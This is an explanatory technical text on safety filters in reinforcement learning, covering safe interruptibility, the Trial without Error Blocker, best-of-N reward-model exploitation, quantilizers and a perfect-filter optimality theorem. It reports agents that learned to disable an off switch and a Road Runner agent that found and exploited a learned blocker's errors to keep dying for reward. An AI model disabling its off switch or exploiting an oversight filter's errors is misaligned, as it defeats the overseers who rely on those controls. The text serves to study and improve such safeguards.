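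Langlois and Everitt suggest choosing deliberately which action to record. A designer could record the executed action for the off switch and the proposed action for the whisky, and Q-learning would then pass both tests. This works only if the override depends solely on the policy's behaviour in the current state. If a supervisor blocks an action because of what the policy would do in other states, the designer cannot treat the override as part of the environment in this way.

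Whether to record the agent's proposals depends partly on whether the safety filter will stay on after training. If it will, the agent can record them, as in one design from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), and may benefit from learning how the filter affects them. But recording proposals can make the agent depend on the filter, as the docking agents did, and can cause action aliasing when the filter is part of the environment. If the filter makes errors, the agent can also learn which proposals get past it.

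Recording the executed action avoids crediting the wrong action, but it does not suit every algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that the critic learn from the executed action and not only from the proposal. Yet in the docking study, PPO agents that recorded the executed action almost never docked. PPO calculates its updates as if its own policy had chosen every recorded action, but the filter chose the corrected ones. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. Recording the executed action helped when the filter chose the nearest safe action but did harm when it substituted an unrelated one. The paper recommends it only for off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that their current policy did not choose. Keeping the proposal and adding a penalty for each intervention worked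 better.

Designers can also reduce the difference between the actions an agent proposes and those it executes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* suggests that the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that applies a pre-shield at every training step, so the agent proposes only permitted actions. This removes the question of which action to record, but if the learner estimates future rewards using only the permitted actions, it still has a reason to move to states where the pre-shield permits more.

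### From tables to neural networks

Orseau and Armstrong argue that even a very capable agent need not resist interruption. They prove that an idealized agent, which learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible in a weaker sense, in which the loss vanishes only on average over time. No computer could run this agent. In the proof, interruptions can also fail, with a probability that shrinks so slowly that about 7 per cent would still fail after a million steps. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the framework to groups of agents that operators can interrupt independently.

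The proofs for practical algorithms assume a separate table entry for every state and action. A neural network shares parameters across states and actions, so an update for one action also changes the estimates for others. In the room example, a network may or may not carry over the high value of the forbidden action from the corner to the rest of the room. Its value for an action that the filter always blocks is a guess based on other actions.

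Experiments by Leike and colleagues provide some evidence that the distinctions also hold in small neural networks. They trained networks with two layers of 100 units for a million steps. Rainbow ignored the off switch and drank the whisky, as tabular Q-learning did. When they replaced Rainbow's update with Sarsa's, it avoided the whisky. A2C, which learns only from its current policy, learned to disable the switch. They excluded the worst five of each algorithm's 20 runs, so the results describe successful training.

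Whether an agent adapts to being overridden depends on whether its learning rule uses the next action that was actually executed. Leike and colleagues instead attributed these results to the difference between on-policy algorithms, which learn the value of the policy they are following, and off-policy ones, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

A routine setting can make Rainbow's learning depend on overrides. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several actual steps before it relies on its own estimate of the rest, and these rewards include the effects of any random or overridden actions along the way. Leike and colleagues turned this setting off because, with three-step returns, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The same setting would probably also give it an incentive to disable the off switch. A designer who relies on an algorithm to ignore overrides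 therefore has to check its exact implementation.

The theory is least developed for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, as PPO does. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one simple policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, on a task with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, where the overriding system favoured the actions the policy was least likely to choose. Evolution strategies exploited this by mostly proposing the worst action, and earned an average reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its proposals almost evenly between the best and middle actions and averaged −0.54, less than it would have earned by choosing at random. It neither ignored the overrides nor adapted to them successfully, and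 Langlois and Everitt left explaining its behaviour precisely to future work.

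## A game-playing agent that found the errors of a learned blocker

Theory does not yet predict how policy-gradient agents respond to overrides, but an experiment showed that such an agent can find and exploit a filter's errors. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games behind a filter that had learned from human examples which actions to block. In one game, the filter worked for about 16 million frames and then almost stopped protecting the agent.

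Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a task without causing a single catastrophe, meaning anything the human overseer would find unacceptable even at the start of training. Because programmers cannot write rules for every such outcome in a complex environment, the team relied on human judgement and trained a neural network to imitate it.

### Training the Blocker

For about four and a half hours, a person watched a new agent play a slowed-down version of the game and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The agent lost points for each blocked action. The system stored each game image with the proposed action and a label for whether the person had intervened. The team then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to predict these labels. Once the Blocker did well on held-out data, it replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

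The Blocker gave each proposed action a score and blocked any that scored above a threshold. Because a missed catastrophe was worse than a false alarm, the team favoured a low threshold and raised it only enough for the agent to learn the game.

Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers had to choose an event in each game to count as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, where a bird flees from a coyote, losing a life on the first level. The agent could avoid each of these by changing its action just before the catastrophe. This made the Blocker's task easier than a car filter's, which has to brake the car long before it reaches a wall.

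### The failure in Road Runner

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by moving on to the second, which takes a long time to master. Researchers already knew that agents discover this trick. The Blocker was supposed to prevent it by stopping every death on the first level.

With an early version of the Blocker, the death rate stayed very low for most of training, apart from a few spikes. After about 16 million frames, the agent found another way to gain points by dying. It involved an unusual situation that the Blocker misclassified, presumably because the situation didn't look like the training images. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. In preliminary experiments, agents had found different errors in an even earlier Blocker.

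The Blocker also failed during the spikes, but the agent's reward fell while they lasted, and deaths soon became rare again. At 16 million frames, the deaths brought more reward, and the agent kept causing them. It needed no knowledge of the Blocker. Random exploration led it to a situation where dying increased its reward, and the learning algorithm made the actions that led there more likely. Saunders and colleagues call this a random search for adversarial examples, inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The penalty did not help, because it applied only to actions that the Blocker caught.

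### The repair

The team looked through the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and found mistakes in the labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels, then retrained the Blocker.

| Oversight | Deaths per frame | One death every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| Early Blocker | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Retrained Blocker | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

The death rate for the early Blocker is an average that includes the long period before the failure. Retraining reduced the rate by a factor of 20, but an agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames. The lower rate also does not show that the retrained Blocker would withstand a longer search.

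The team learned of the error from the agent's deaths and could then fix it easily. The held-out test may have missed the error because its labels came from the same human overseers. If those labels contained the same mistakes, the test would have counted some of the Blocker's errors as correct.

### The other two games

In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked without retraining on agents with other network designs or a different learning algorithm, and on an agent previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

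Saunders and colleagues attribute the difference to the simplicity of the catastrophes, but the rewards also differed. Entering the forbidden zone in Pong earns no points. In Space Invaders, a player can shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it, but the agents did not appear to use this tactic, and blocking it did not lower their scores. In Road Runner, the catastrophes were more varied and one kind was rewarded, so comparing the games does not show whether simplicity or reward mattered more. The Pong agent that sought out the forbidden zone is the best evidence that a simple rule can be enough. However, it had learned to do so before the Blocker was added, so the experiment tested the Blocker against repeated attempts more than against a long, rewarded search for errors.

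The team also trained agents without the Blocker, penalizing them heavily for catastrophes, but these agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the likely reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as training continues. Even after an agent mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent stopped attempting forbidden actions only when the researchers switched off learning and made it always choose its most likely action.

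### Why a low error rate can mislead

A filter's error rate is an average over the data used to measure it. Once the policy starts training behind the filter, it produces its own data, and training shifts it toward whatever gets more reward. If some of the filter's errors lead to high reward, the policy will encounter them more often than they occurred in the test data. By the time the Road Runner agent found its new trick, it had played 800 times as many frames as the Blocker's training set contained.

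The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an ordinary policy proposes actions, and 1 in 10,000 of those the filter passes is unsafe. Suppose also that the unsafe actions earn more than any safe one. If an optimizer draws $N$ of the passed actions at random and keeps the one with the highest reward, its choice is safe only if all $N$ draws are safe. The probability of an unsafe choice is therefore

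$$1-(1-0.0001)^N.$$

The chance of an unsafe choice is 0.01 per cent for one draw, about 1 per cent for 100 draws, 9.5 per cent for 1,000, and 63 per cent for 10,000. With 100,000 draws, an unsafe choice is practically certain, even though the filter's error rate on each draw stays the same. A full maximizer, which takes the best available action, always makes an unsafe choice.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study the same problem in language models. A common method, called best-of-N, generates $N$ answers to a question and keeps the one that a reward model, a network trained to estimate quality, scores highest. A reward model that overrates a bad answer has the same effect on this choice as a filter that passes a profitable unsafe action. Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much worse the chosen answer is, on average, than the answers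 of a good reference policy. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

$C$ measures how rarely the base model produces answers as good as the reference policy's, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's average squared error on the base model's ordinary answers. As $N$ grows, the candidates are more likely to include a good answer, which shrinks the first term, but also more likely to include one that the reward model misjudges, which increases the second.

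Huang and colleagues also prove that in some problems the loss does grow about as fast as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with $N$ and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. They point out that it may be impossible to know in advance at what $N$ the decline will begin. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in designing intelligent agents, makes a related point about testing, that failures caused by a system's own optimization appear only once that optimization is powerful enough.

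### Choosing less than the best action

Designers can also limit how strongly the policy selects for reward. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer for this purpose in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted base distribution by reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. For example, with $q=0.01$, it picks from the best 1 per cent. The base distribution might describe how likely a person is to take each action. *Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten.

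Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee, which follows from a property of the quantilizer's probabilities. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution, and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the top fraction get probability zero. The actions above the cut-off have a total probability of $q$ under the base distribution, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by $q$ to make them add up to 1. An action exactly at the cut-off may get less. In every case,

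$$Q(a)\le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Adding this up over all unsafe actions that the filter passes gives

$$Q(\text{unsafe})\le \frac{D(\text{unsafe})}{q}=\frac{0.0001}{0.01}=1\%.$$

The bound does not depend on which actions are unsafe or how much reward they bring. The same reasoning applies when harms vary in size, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times its value under the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the factor as 10 for $q=0.1$ and 100 for $q=0.01$.

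Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee earns more reward. If a strategy gives some action $a$ a probability above $D(a)/q$, the guarantee fails if all the harm lies in that action. Every strategy with the guarantee must therefore keep each action's probability at or below $D(a)/q$. A quantilizer earns the most reward possible under that limit because it gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

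### Limits on KL divergence

A more common method, especially for language models, limits the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base distribution. For a policy $P$, this is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,D)=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{D(a)},$$

measured in nats. It averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each action has become. If a share $e$ of the base actions is unsafe, the smallest divergence that lets a policy take unsafe actions with probability $\alpha$ is

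$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{e}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-e}.$$

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an equivalent formula for a policy that usually follows the base distribution but sometimes takes one rare action. With $e=0.0001$ and a limit of 1 nat, the largest possible $\alpha$ is about 0.16.

| Policy | Chance of an unsafe action | If the filter makes no errors |
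|---|---|---|
| Full maximizer | 100% | 0 |
| Best of 10,000 draws | 63% | 0 |
| Within 1 nat of the base | up to about 16% | 0 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.01$ | at most 1% | 0 |

In the last column, every action that the filter passes is safe, so the optimizer cannot select an unsafe one, and limiting it would only reduce its reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) similarly finds that choosing the highest-scoring answer is better when the reward model has no error, but that a softer choice can be better when it has some.

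A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ is 4.6 nats from the base, much further than the KL-limited policy, but its worst case is far better. This is because KL divergence uses the logarithm of each action's change in probability, weighted by how often the policy takes that action. The KL-limited policy in the table makes unsafe actions about 1,555 times more likely, but the logarithm of 1,555 is only 7.3, and the policy takes these actions only 16 per cent of the time. The quantilizer makes no action more than 100 times more likely. A quantilizer 1 nat from the base would have $q=0.37$ and take unsafe actions at most 0.027 per cent of the time.

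The 16 per cent is a worst case, and how close a KL-limited policy gets to it depends on how much reward the errors yield. Suppose the rewards of safe actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the policy maximizes its reward within a KL limit of 1 nat. If every unsafe action has a reward of 1, the policy takes one only about 0.07 per cent of the time, because many safe actions are almost as good. If the reward is 2, the rate is about 7 per cent, and it approaches 16 per cent as the reward grows. The quantilizer's rate stays at 1 per cent whatever the reward, as long as the unsafe actions rank at the top.

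*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves a related result for policies that trade reward against a KL penalty. If rewards are bounded, such a policy can raise the probability of any action by at most a fixed factor over the base policy. Kwa and colleagues show that when a few errors can earn extremely large rewards, a policy can have a very high average reward and almost no KL divergence while doing no better at the real task than the base policy. Low divergence therefore does not establish that a policy earned its extra reward by doing the task better.

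Huang and colleagues propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which uses the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. This makes the penalty far larger when a rare action becomes much more likely. For a given penalty strength, their method guarantees a minimum level of performance no matter how many answers the model generates. Like a quantilizer, the resulting policy limits the factor by which any answer's probability can increase.

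### What quantilizing costs

The limit also applies to good actions. Suppose 1 in 1,000 base actions solves a task safely, the unsafe actions get a higher reward, and all other actions get none.

| $q$ | Solves the task safely | Unsafe action | Earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Reducing $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes success and failure both ten times as likely. If the safe rewards were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ would earn an average of about 0.995 from its safe choices. Quantilizing therefore sacrifices little reward when the base distribution often does well, and much more when the task requires something the base distribution rarely does.

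Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee because the small risks add up. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Designers can instead rank whole runs of the task and quantilize over those, but then they need enough runs to choose from.

Carey applied quantilizers to whole runs in three simulated tasks whose rewards did not match what the designer wanted. For example, a one-legged robot meant to hop forward earned reward for leaning forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents exploited the mismatch in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But the hopping task, with $q=0.01$, was the only one where a quantilizer clearly beat an agent that just imitated the human demonstrations.

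In a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The theory assumes exact sampling from the top fraction, whereas here a network had to learn to play from it. The data contained 380 human runs, so the top 1 per cent was about four runs. All of these tasks tested quantilizing without a safety filter.

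### Whether the base distribution deserves trust

The 1 per cent bound depends on the error rate assumed for the filter. If 1 in 100 of the base actions that pass the filter is unsafe, the bound for a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ rises to 100 per cent and is no longer useful. Designers therefore need a reliable estimate of how often the filter passes unsafe actions from the base distribution, which is hard to get when such actions are rare.

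The Pong data contained about 20,000 observations, of which 120 were attempted catastrophes. Even if the Blocker had identified all 120 correctly in an independent test, its true miss rate could have been as high as about 2.5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Since the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, as many as 1.5 in 10,000 passed actions could have been unsafe, slightly more than the rate assumed in the calculations above.

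Collecting more examples takes longer as the agent improves. The overseer took about 0.8 seconds per observation, and collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days.

The data can also leave out whole types of danger. In Space Invaders, once the overseer had blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and rarely came near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples for all three would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right. An error rate measured on the original data would have included almost no shots at the other two barriers.

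### Errors that do not pay or that the agent cannot reach

The 63 per cent figure assumes that every unsafe action earns more reward than every safe one. Many errors earn no reward, as the early spikes in Road Runner illustrate. If reward is unrelated to safety, the best of 10,000 draws is unsafe only 0.01 per cent of the time, the same as a single draw.

A small share of high-reward errors is enough to change this. If 1 in 100 of the filter's errors earns the highest reward and the rest earn no more than ordinary safe actions, the chance of an unsafe choice is about 1 per cent with 10,000 draws and 63 per cent with a million. With fewer high-reward errors, the optimizer has to search longer, but the risk disappears only if it can't reach any of them.

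Kwa and colleagues provide evidence that a policy cannot practically exploit some reward model errors. They used an optimization method to find text sequences that a reward model would score unusually highly. The best sequence was so unlikely under the base language model that using it 1 per cent of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A policy could gain far more at the same divergence by choosing better ordinary answers. The reward models they tested also showed little sign of the extreme scores that would let a policy gain a lot from rare errors. However, they warn that future reward models may differ, and that low KL divergence alone does not explain why current training works.

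Reinforcement learning agents do not draw actions independently, so they may reach errors earlier or later than the formula predicts. An agent is unlikely to find an error that would increase its reward if every route to it lowers the reward, but if each step towards the error brings slightly more reward than the last, the learning algorithm can lead the agent there much faster than random draws would. The number of training steps is therefore only a rough measure of how thoroughly an agent has searched.

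A filter's errors are most likely to increase reward in the tasks where the filter is most useful, because in those tasks the reward encourages dangerous behaviour. In Road Runner, the Blocker had to stop a kind of death that earned points, so the agent would earn points from any such death that the Blocker missed. Similarly, a policy that earns more reward by going further towards the edge of a safe set also earns more when an error lets it cross. Such errors do not always lead to a collapse, however. *Turning Safety into Competence* describes robot policies that learned to cooperate with a fixed learned filter.

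## A proof that optimizing behind a perfect filter costs nothing

If a filter makes no errors, an optimizer has none to exploit, and restricting it only reduces reward. Oh and colleagues prove that an agent trained only for reward, behind a perfect filter, can do as well in the long run as the best agent that never takes an unsafe action. Their result is the strongest argument for leaving the task policy unrestricted.

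Oh and colleagues argue that filtering does not inherently reduce performance. The theorem answers a common complaint that hard safety limits during training interfere with learning and cap what a policy can eventually achieve. Chattering, dependence and action aliasing all seem to support this complaint, and Oh and colleagues cite chattering themselves.

### The safe problem and the filtered problem

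They start with an ordinary Markov decision process and add a set $\mathcal F$ of failure states that the system must never enter. The agent's problem is then

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr[s_t\notin\mathcal F\ \text{for all } t]=1.$$

They call this a safety-critical Markov decision process. The agent maximizes its average reward, but it must stay safe on every run. A policy that fails once in a million runs does not qualify, however high its average reward.

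Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest safe set. An action is safe in a state $s$ of $\Omega^*$ if every state that could follow is also in $\Omega^*$, and $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ denotes the set of safe actions in $s$. Oh and colleagues show that a policy starting in $\Omega^*$ is certain never to fail if and only if it chooses only safe actions. A policy that chooses only safe actions stays in $\Omega^*$, which contains no failures. Conversely, suppose a policy could leave $\Omega^*$ and still be certain never to fail. The states it could then pass through would form a safe set, and adding them to $\Omega^*$ would produce a larger safe set, which contradicts the definition of $\Omega^*$ as the largest.

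A perfect filter $\phi$ turns each proposal $a$ into an executed action $\phi(s,a)$ and meets two conditions in every state of $\Omega^*$:

1. $\phi(s,a)$ is a safe action, whatever the agent proposes.
2. $\phi(s,a)=a$ if the proposal is already safe.

The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so a filter that brakes hard can be as perfect as one that makes the smallest possible correction.

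Oh and colleagues define a filtered Markov decision process, in which the filter is part of the environment. When the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$, it receives the reward and next state that $\phi(s,a)$ produces. For the agent, this is an ordinary learning problem except that no action can cause a failure.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has three parts.

1. **Safety.** Whatever policies a learning algorithm produces during training, the filtered system never leaves $\Omega^*$.
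2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. **Optimality.** If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered process, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

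Safety follows from the step-by-step argument behind every filter's guarantee. Convergence follows because the filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process with fixed rules and bounded rewards, so existing convergence proofs apply unchanged.

The proof of optimality compares what the agent can propose with what the system can execute. In one example decision, a car can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast. These choices are worth 3, 5 and 9, counting all later rewards, but driving fast is unsafe, so the best safe choice is worth 5. The table shows what each proposal earns behind four filters.

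| Filter | Propose slow | Propose medium | Propose fast | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, replaces fast with medium | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Perfect, replaces fast with slow | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Too strict, allows only slow | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Too lax, lets fast through | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9, unsafely |

Behind either perfect filter, every proposal has the effect of some safe action, so the agent cannot get more than 5. Every safe action also remains available, because the agent can simply propose it, so the agent can always get 5. In general, for any estimate $V$ of the value of the next state $s'$,

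$$\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\bigl\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]\bigr\}=\max_{u\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\bigl\{r(s,u)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]\bigr\}.$$

The left side comes from the Bellman equation of the filtered problem, and the right side from the Bellman equation of the safety-critical problem. When rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1, a Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution, so the two problems have the same optimal value in every state of $\Omega^*$.

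It remains to connect training with deployment. A policy run through the filter in the real environment executes the same actions, with the same probabilities, as it did in the filtered process, so it earns the same return. Writing $V_\phi$ for values in the filtered problem and $V_{\text{SC}}$ for values in the safety-critical one,

$$V_{\text{SC}}^{\text{executed}}(s)=V_\phi^{\pi}(s)\ \ge\ V_\phi^{*}(s)-\varepsilon=V_{\text{SC}}^{*}(s)-\varepsilon.$$

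The middle inequality is the assumption that training came within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, and the two equalities hold because of the filter. More optimization shrinks $\varepsilon$, so using a stronger optimizer behind a perfect filter only improves the result.

"Costs nothing" means that optimizing behind the filter earns as much reward as the best safe policy. A reckless car could still earn 9, more than any safe one. When unsafe behavior earns more, a safe policy has to give up the difference however it is trained, and the theorem shows only that the filter doesn't reduce the reward any further.

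### Where the assumptions enter

Both conditions on a perfect filter are necessary, as the last two rows of the table illustrate. Blocking medium speed lowers the agent's reward by 2, and letting fast through makes the unsafe choice the best one. The safety part of the theorem requires only a valid filter, meaning one that never lets the system leave a safe set, even if it also blocks some harmless actions.

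The proof requires the largest safe set, $\Omega^*$, to contain at least one state. If a gust of wind can have any strength, as in the common bell-curve model of noise, there may be no action certain to keep a car off the wall, in which case $\Omega^*$ is empty. Oh and colleagues consider systems that engineers design to handle disturbances of unknown but limited size. Training and operation must also start inside $\Omega^*$, because no policy can rule out failure from outside it.

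The filter has to stay fixed throughout training. If engineers retrain it or adjust its margins partway through, the agent's environment changes, and convergence proofs that assume fixed rules no longer apply. Other learning agents cause the same difficulty. *Turning Safety into Competence*, a paper on training robots for a competitive game, notes that the theorem does not carry over directly to such games, because each player's reward and safety depend on what its opponent does. The paper proves a version for games in which every player has a perfect filter. If neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy in the filtered game, then neither can do better by switching to another safe strategy. The result does not cover an opponent willing to play unsafely.

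Bounded rewards keep the values finite. For example, with a reward of at most 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, no return can exceed 100. Without a bound, the argument that both problems have the same unique solution no longer holds.

The last assumption is that the policy keeps its training filter when it is deployed. Removing the filter voids the safety guarantee, and swapping one perfect filter for another can reduce performance. Suppose the car trains behind the filter that replaces fast with medium. Proposing fast and proposing medium then both earn 5, so training may settle on fast. If the designers deploy this policy with the filter that replaces fast with slow, the car is still safe but earns only 3.

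The convergence part carries over the usual conditions on learning rates and exploration. It covers algorithms that record the agent's proposals, since those are the actions of the filtered process. This avoids one obstacle from the theory of interruptible agents, because the agent can try every proposal as often as the proofs require, even if the filter never executes some of them. But the convergence part is weaker than it first appears, because an algorithm can converge without reaching the optimum. The policy in the earlier example of action aliasing did this when it got stuck at an unsafe proposal. The optimality part starts from a policy that is already close to the best, and it doesn't show how to find one behind a filter that flattens the learning signal.

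### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. The agent drives a small car with two separately powered wheels. In the Goal task, it earns reward for approaching and reaching a target while avoiding four pillars and staying inside a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving along a circle inside the wall, and driving faster increases both the reward and the risk of hitting the wall.

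The car's sensors give 72 measurements in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many to calculate the largest safe set exactly. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to train a fallback controller and a network that estimates how safe each state is, and built two filters from them.

The value-based filter switches to the fallback if the network's estimate is too low. The rollout-based filter is a predictive filter that simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback and allows the proposal only if the car ends up moving at less than 0.01 metres per second. A stationary car cannot hit anything in these tasks, so this filter is valid as long as the simulation matches what the car does. That is easy to ensure when the car is itself simulated.

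For comparison, they trained unfiltered agents with the filtered agents' algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), ending the episode at every violation. They also trained agents with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which caps the expected cost of violations. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

| Method | Violations in training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
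|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | None | About the same as SAC | Highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | Some, but fewer than SAC or CPO | About the same as SAC | About the same as SAC |
| SAC, no filter | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | Reference | Reference |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower; caught up with longer training | Very little; later about the same as SAC |

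Across both tasks and all seeds, the agents behind the rollout-based filter drove for 1.25 million steps without a violation. On Circle, they learned substantially faster than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest the filter cut out the unsafe attempts that Circle encourages, so more of the agents' experience was useful. On Goal, where the direct route is often safe, the filter made little difference to learning speed.

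The counts exclude the training needed to build the filter, and the comparison omits failures during that training. The fallback and its safety network trained for two million steps, at least 13 times as long as any of the SAC task policies. The counts also exclude the computing time the rollout-based filter needs to simulate up to 100 steps ahead for every step the car takes. The researchers tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations, which favours that filter. The CPO agents had networks with layers of 64 units while the SAC agents had 256, so CPO's slow progress may have causes other than its treatment of safety. The threshold and network sizes do not affect the most important comparison, between SAC with and without the rollout-based filter, but the extra training and computation do, because only the filtered agents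 need them.

Neither filter was perfect. The value-based filter missed some dangers. The rollout-based filter was valid, but it rejects any action from which its own fallback cannot stop in time, even if another manoeuvre would have been safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a filter of this type and guarantees its safety but not its performance. In the paper's extreme case, the fallback can only hold a robot still at a resting point, so the filter approves only actions that leave the robot at rest. A better fallback lets the filter approve more actions. The good returns in the car tests suggest that the learned fallback was good enough for those tasks, but no one knows the best possible safe return there, so the tests cannot confirm that the agents reached it.

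In a simpler experiment in *FAITH*, the best safe policy is known exactly, so trained policies can be compared with it. A point moves along a line and has to stay between −1 and 1, but its reward is highest at −2 and 2. The best safe policy earns −219.37, and policies trained with PPO behind an exact filter averaged −219.40. This comes close to directly confirming the theorem, though only for a system with two state variables.

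### Policy and filter as a pair

The theorem concerns the actions the system executes, which depend on the policy and the filter together, not what the policy would do alone. An agent that always requests full speed and relies on the filter to correct its actions can be optimal, provided that what the filter executes is the best safe action. The docking agents' dependence on their filter is therefore not a defect if the system always runs the two together.

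Designers who accept this argument should treat the policy and filter as one product by training the policy with the filter on, testing the two together, and retraining or at least retesting the policy whenever they change the filter. The filter doesn't depend on the task. Oh and colleagues note that designers need to build it only once for any number of task policies, as long as the machine's behaviour and the definition of failure stay the same.

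Adding a filter only after training gives up this advantage, because the policy was trained without the filter's corrections. In the simulations of *Safety Filtering While Training*, drone policies trained without a filter or any penalty for violations scored 222 out of 250 when flown without a filter and 200 with one. Part of that drop comes from enforcing limits that the unfiltered drones ignored. But policies trained with the filter, safe starts and a moderate correction penalty scored 214 within the same limits, so about 14 of the 22 lost points seem avoidable. This split is rough, because scores varied by about 15 points between runs. *Turning Safety into Competence* reports a larger effect in a game where a robot attacks or defends a line. Three of four comparison methods won less often when the researchers added a filter after training, and the win rate of the best of them fell from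 68 to 46 per cent.

### Whether the policy should know its filter

*Safety Filtering While Training* appears to contradict the theorem. It argues that designers usually build controllers without regard to the filter, that these controllers don't choose the best actions for the filtered system, and that training should make the policy account for the filter. But Oh and colleagues write that the policy can train "entirely agnostic to the safety filter" and lose nothing.

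Both positions have the agent train with the filter running. Oh and colleagues use "agnostic" to mean that the agent needs no description of the filter and no extra reward term, since it learns the filter's effects as it learns the rest of its environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes between filtering only at deployment, filtering during training, and filtering during training while also feeding the corrections or safety margins into the learning signal. The theorem supports filtering during training and shows that the additional signal is unnecessary for reaching the best achievable return. The remaining disagreement is about whether a correction penalty is worth having.

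The theorem gives no reason to penalize the agent for triggering the filter if return is all that matters. The penalty's benefits are ones the theorem doesn't cover. It restores a gradient where aliasing has removed it, so the agent may reach the optimum sooner. It also makes a policy that never triggers the filter score higher than one that triggers it at every step, when both lead to the same executed actions and therefore earn the same return.

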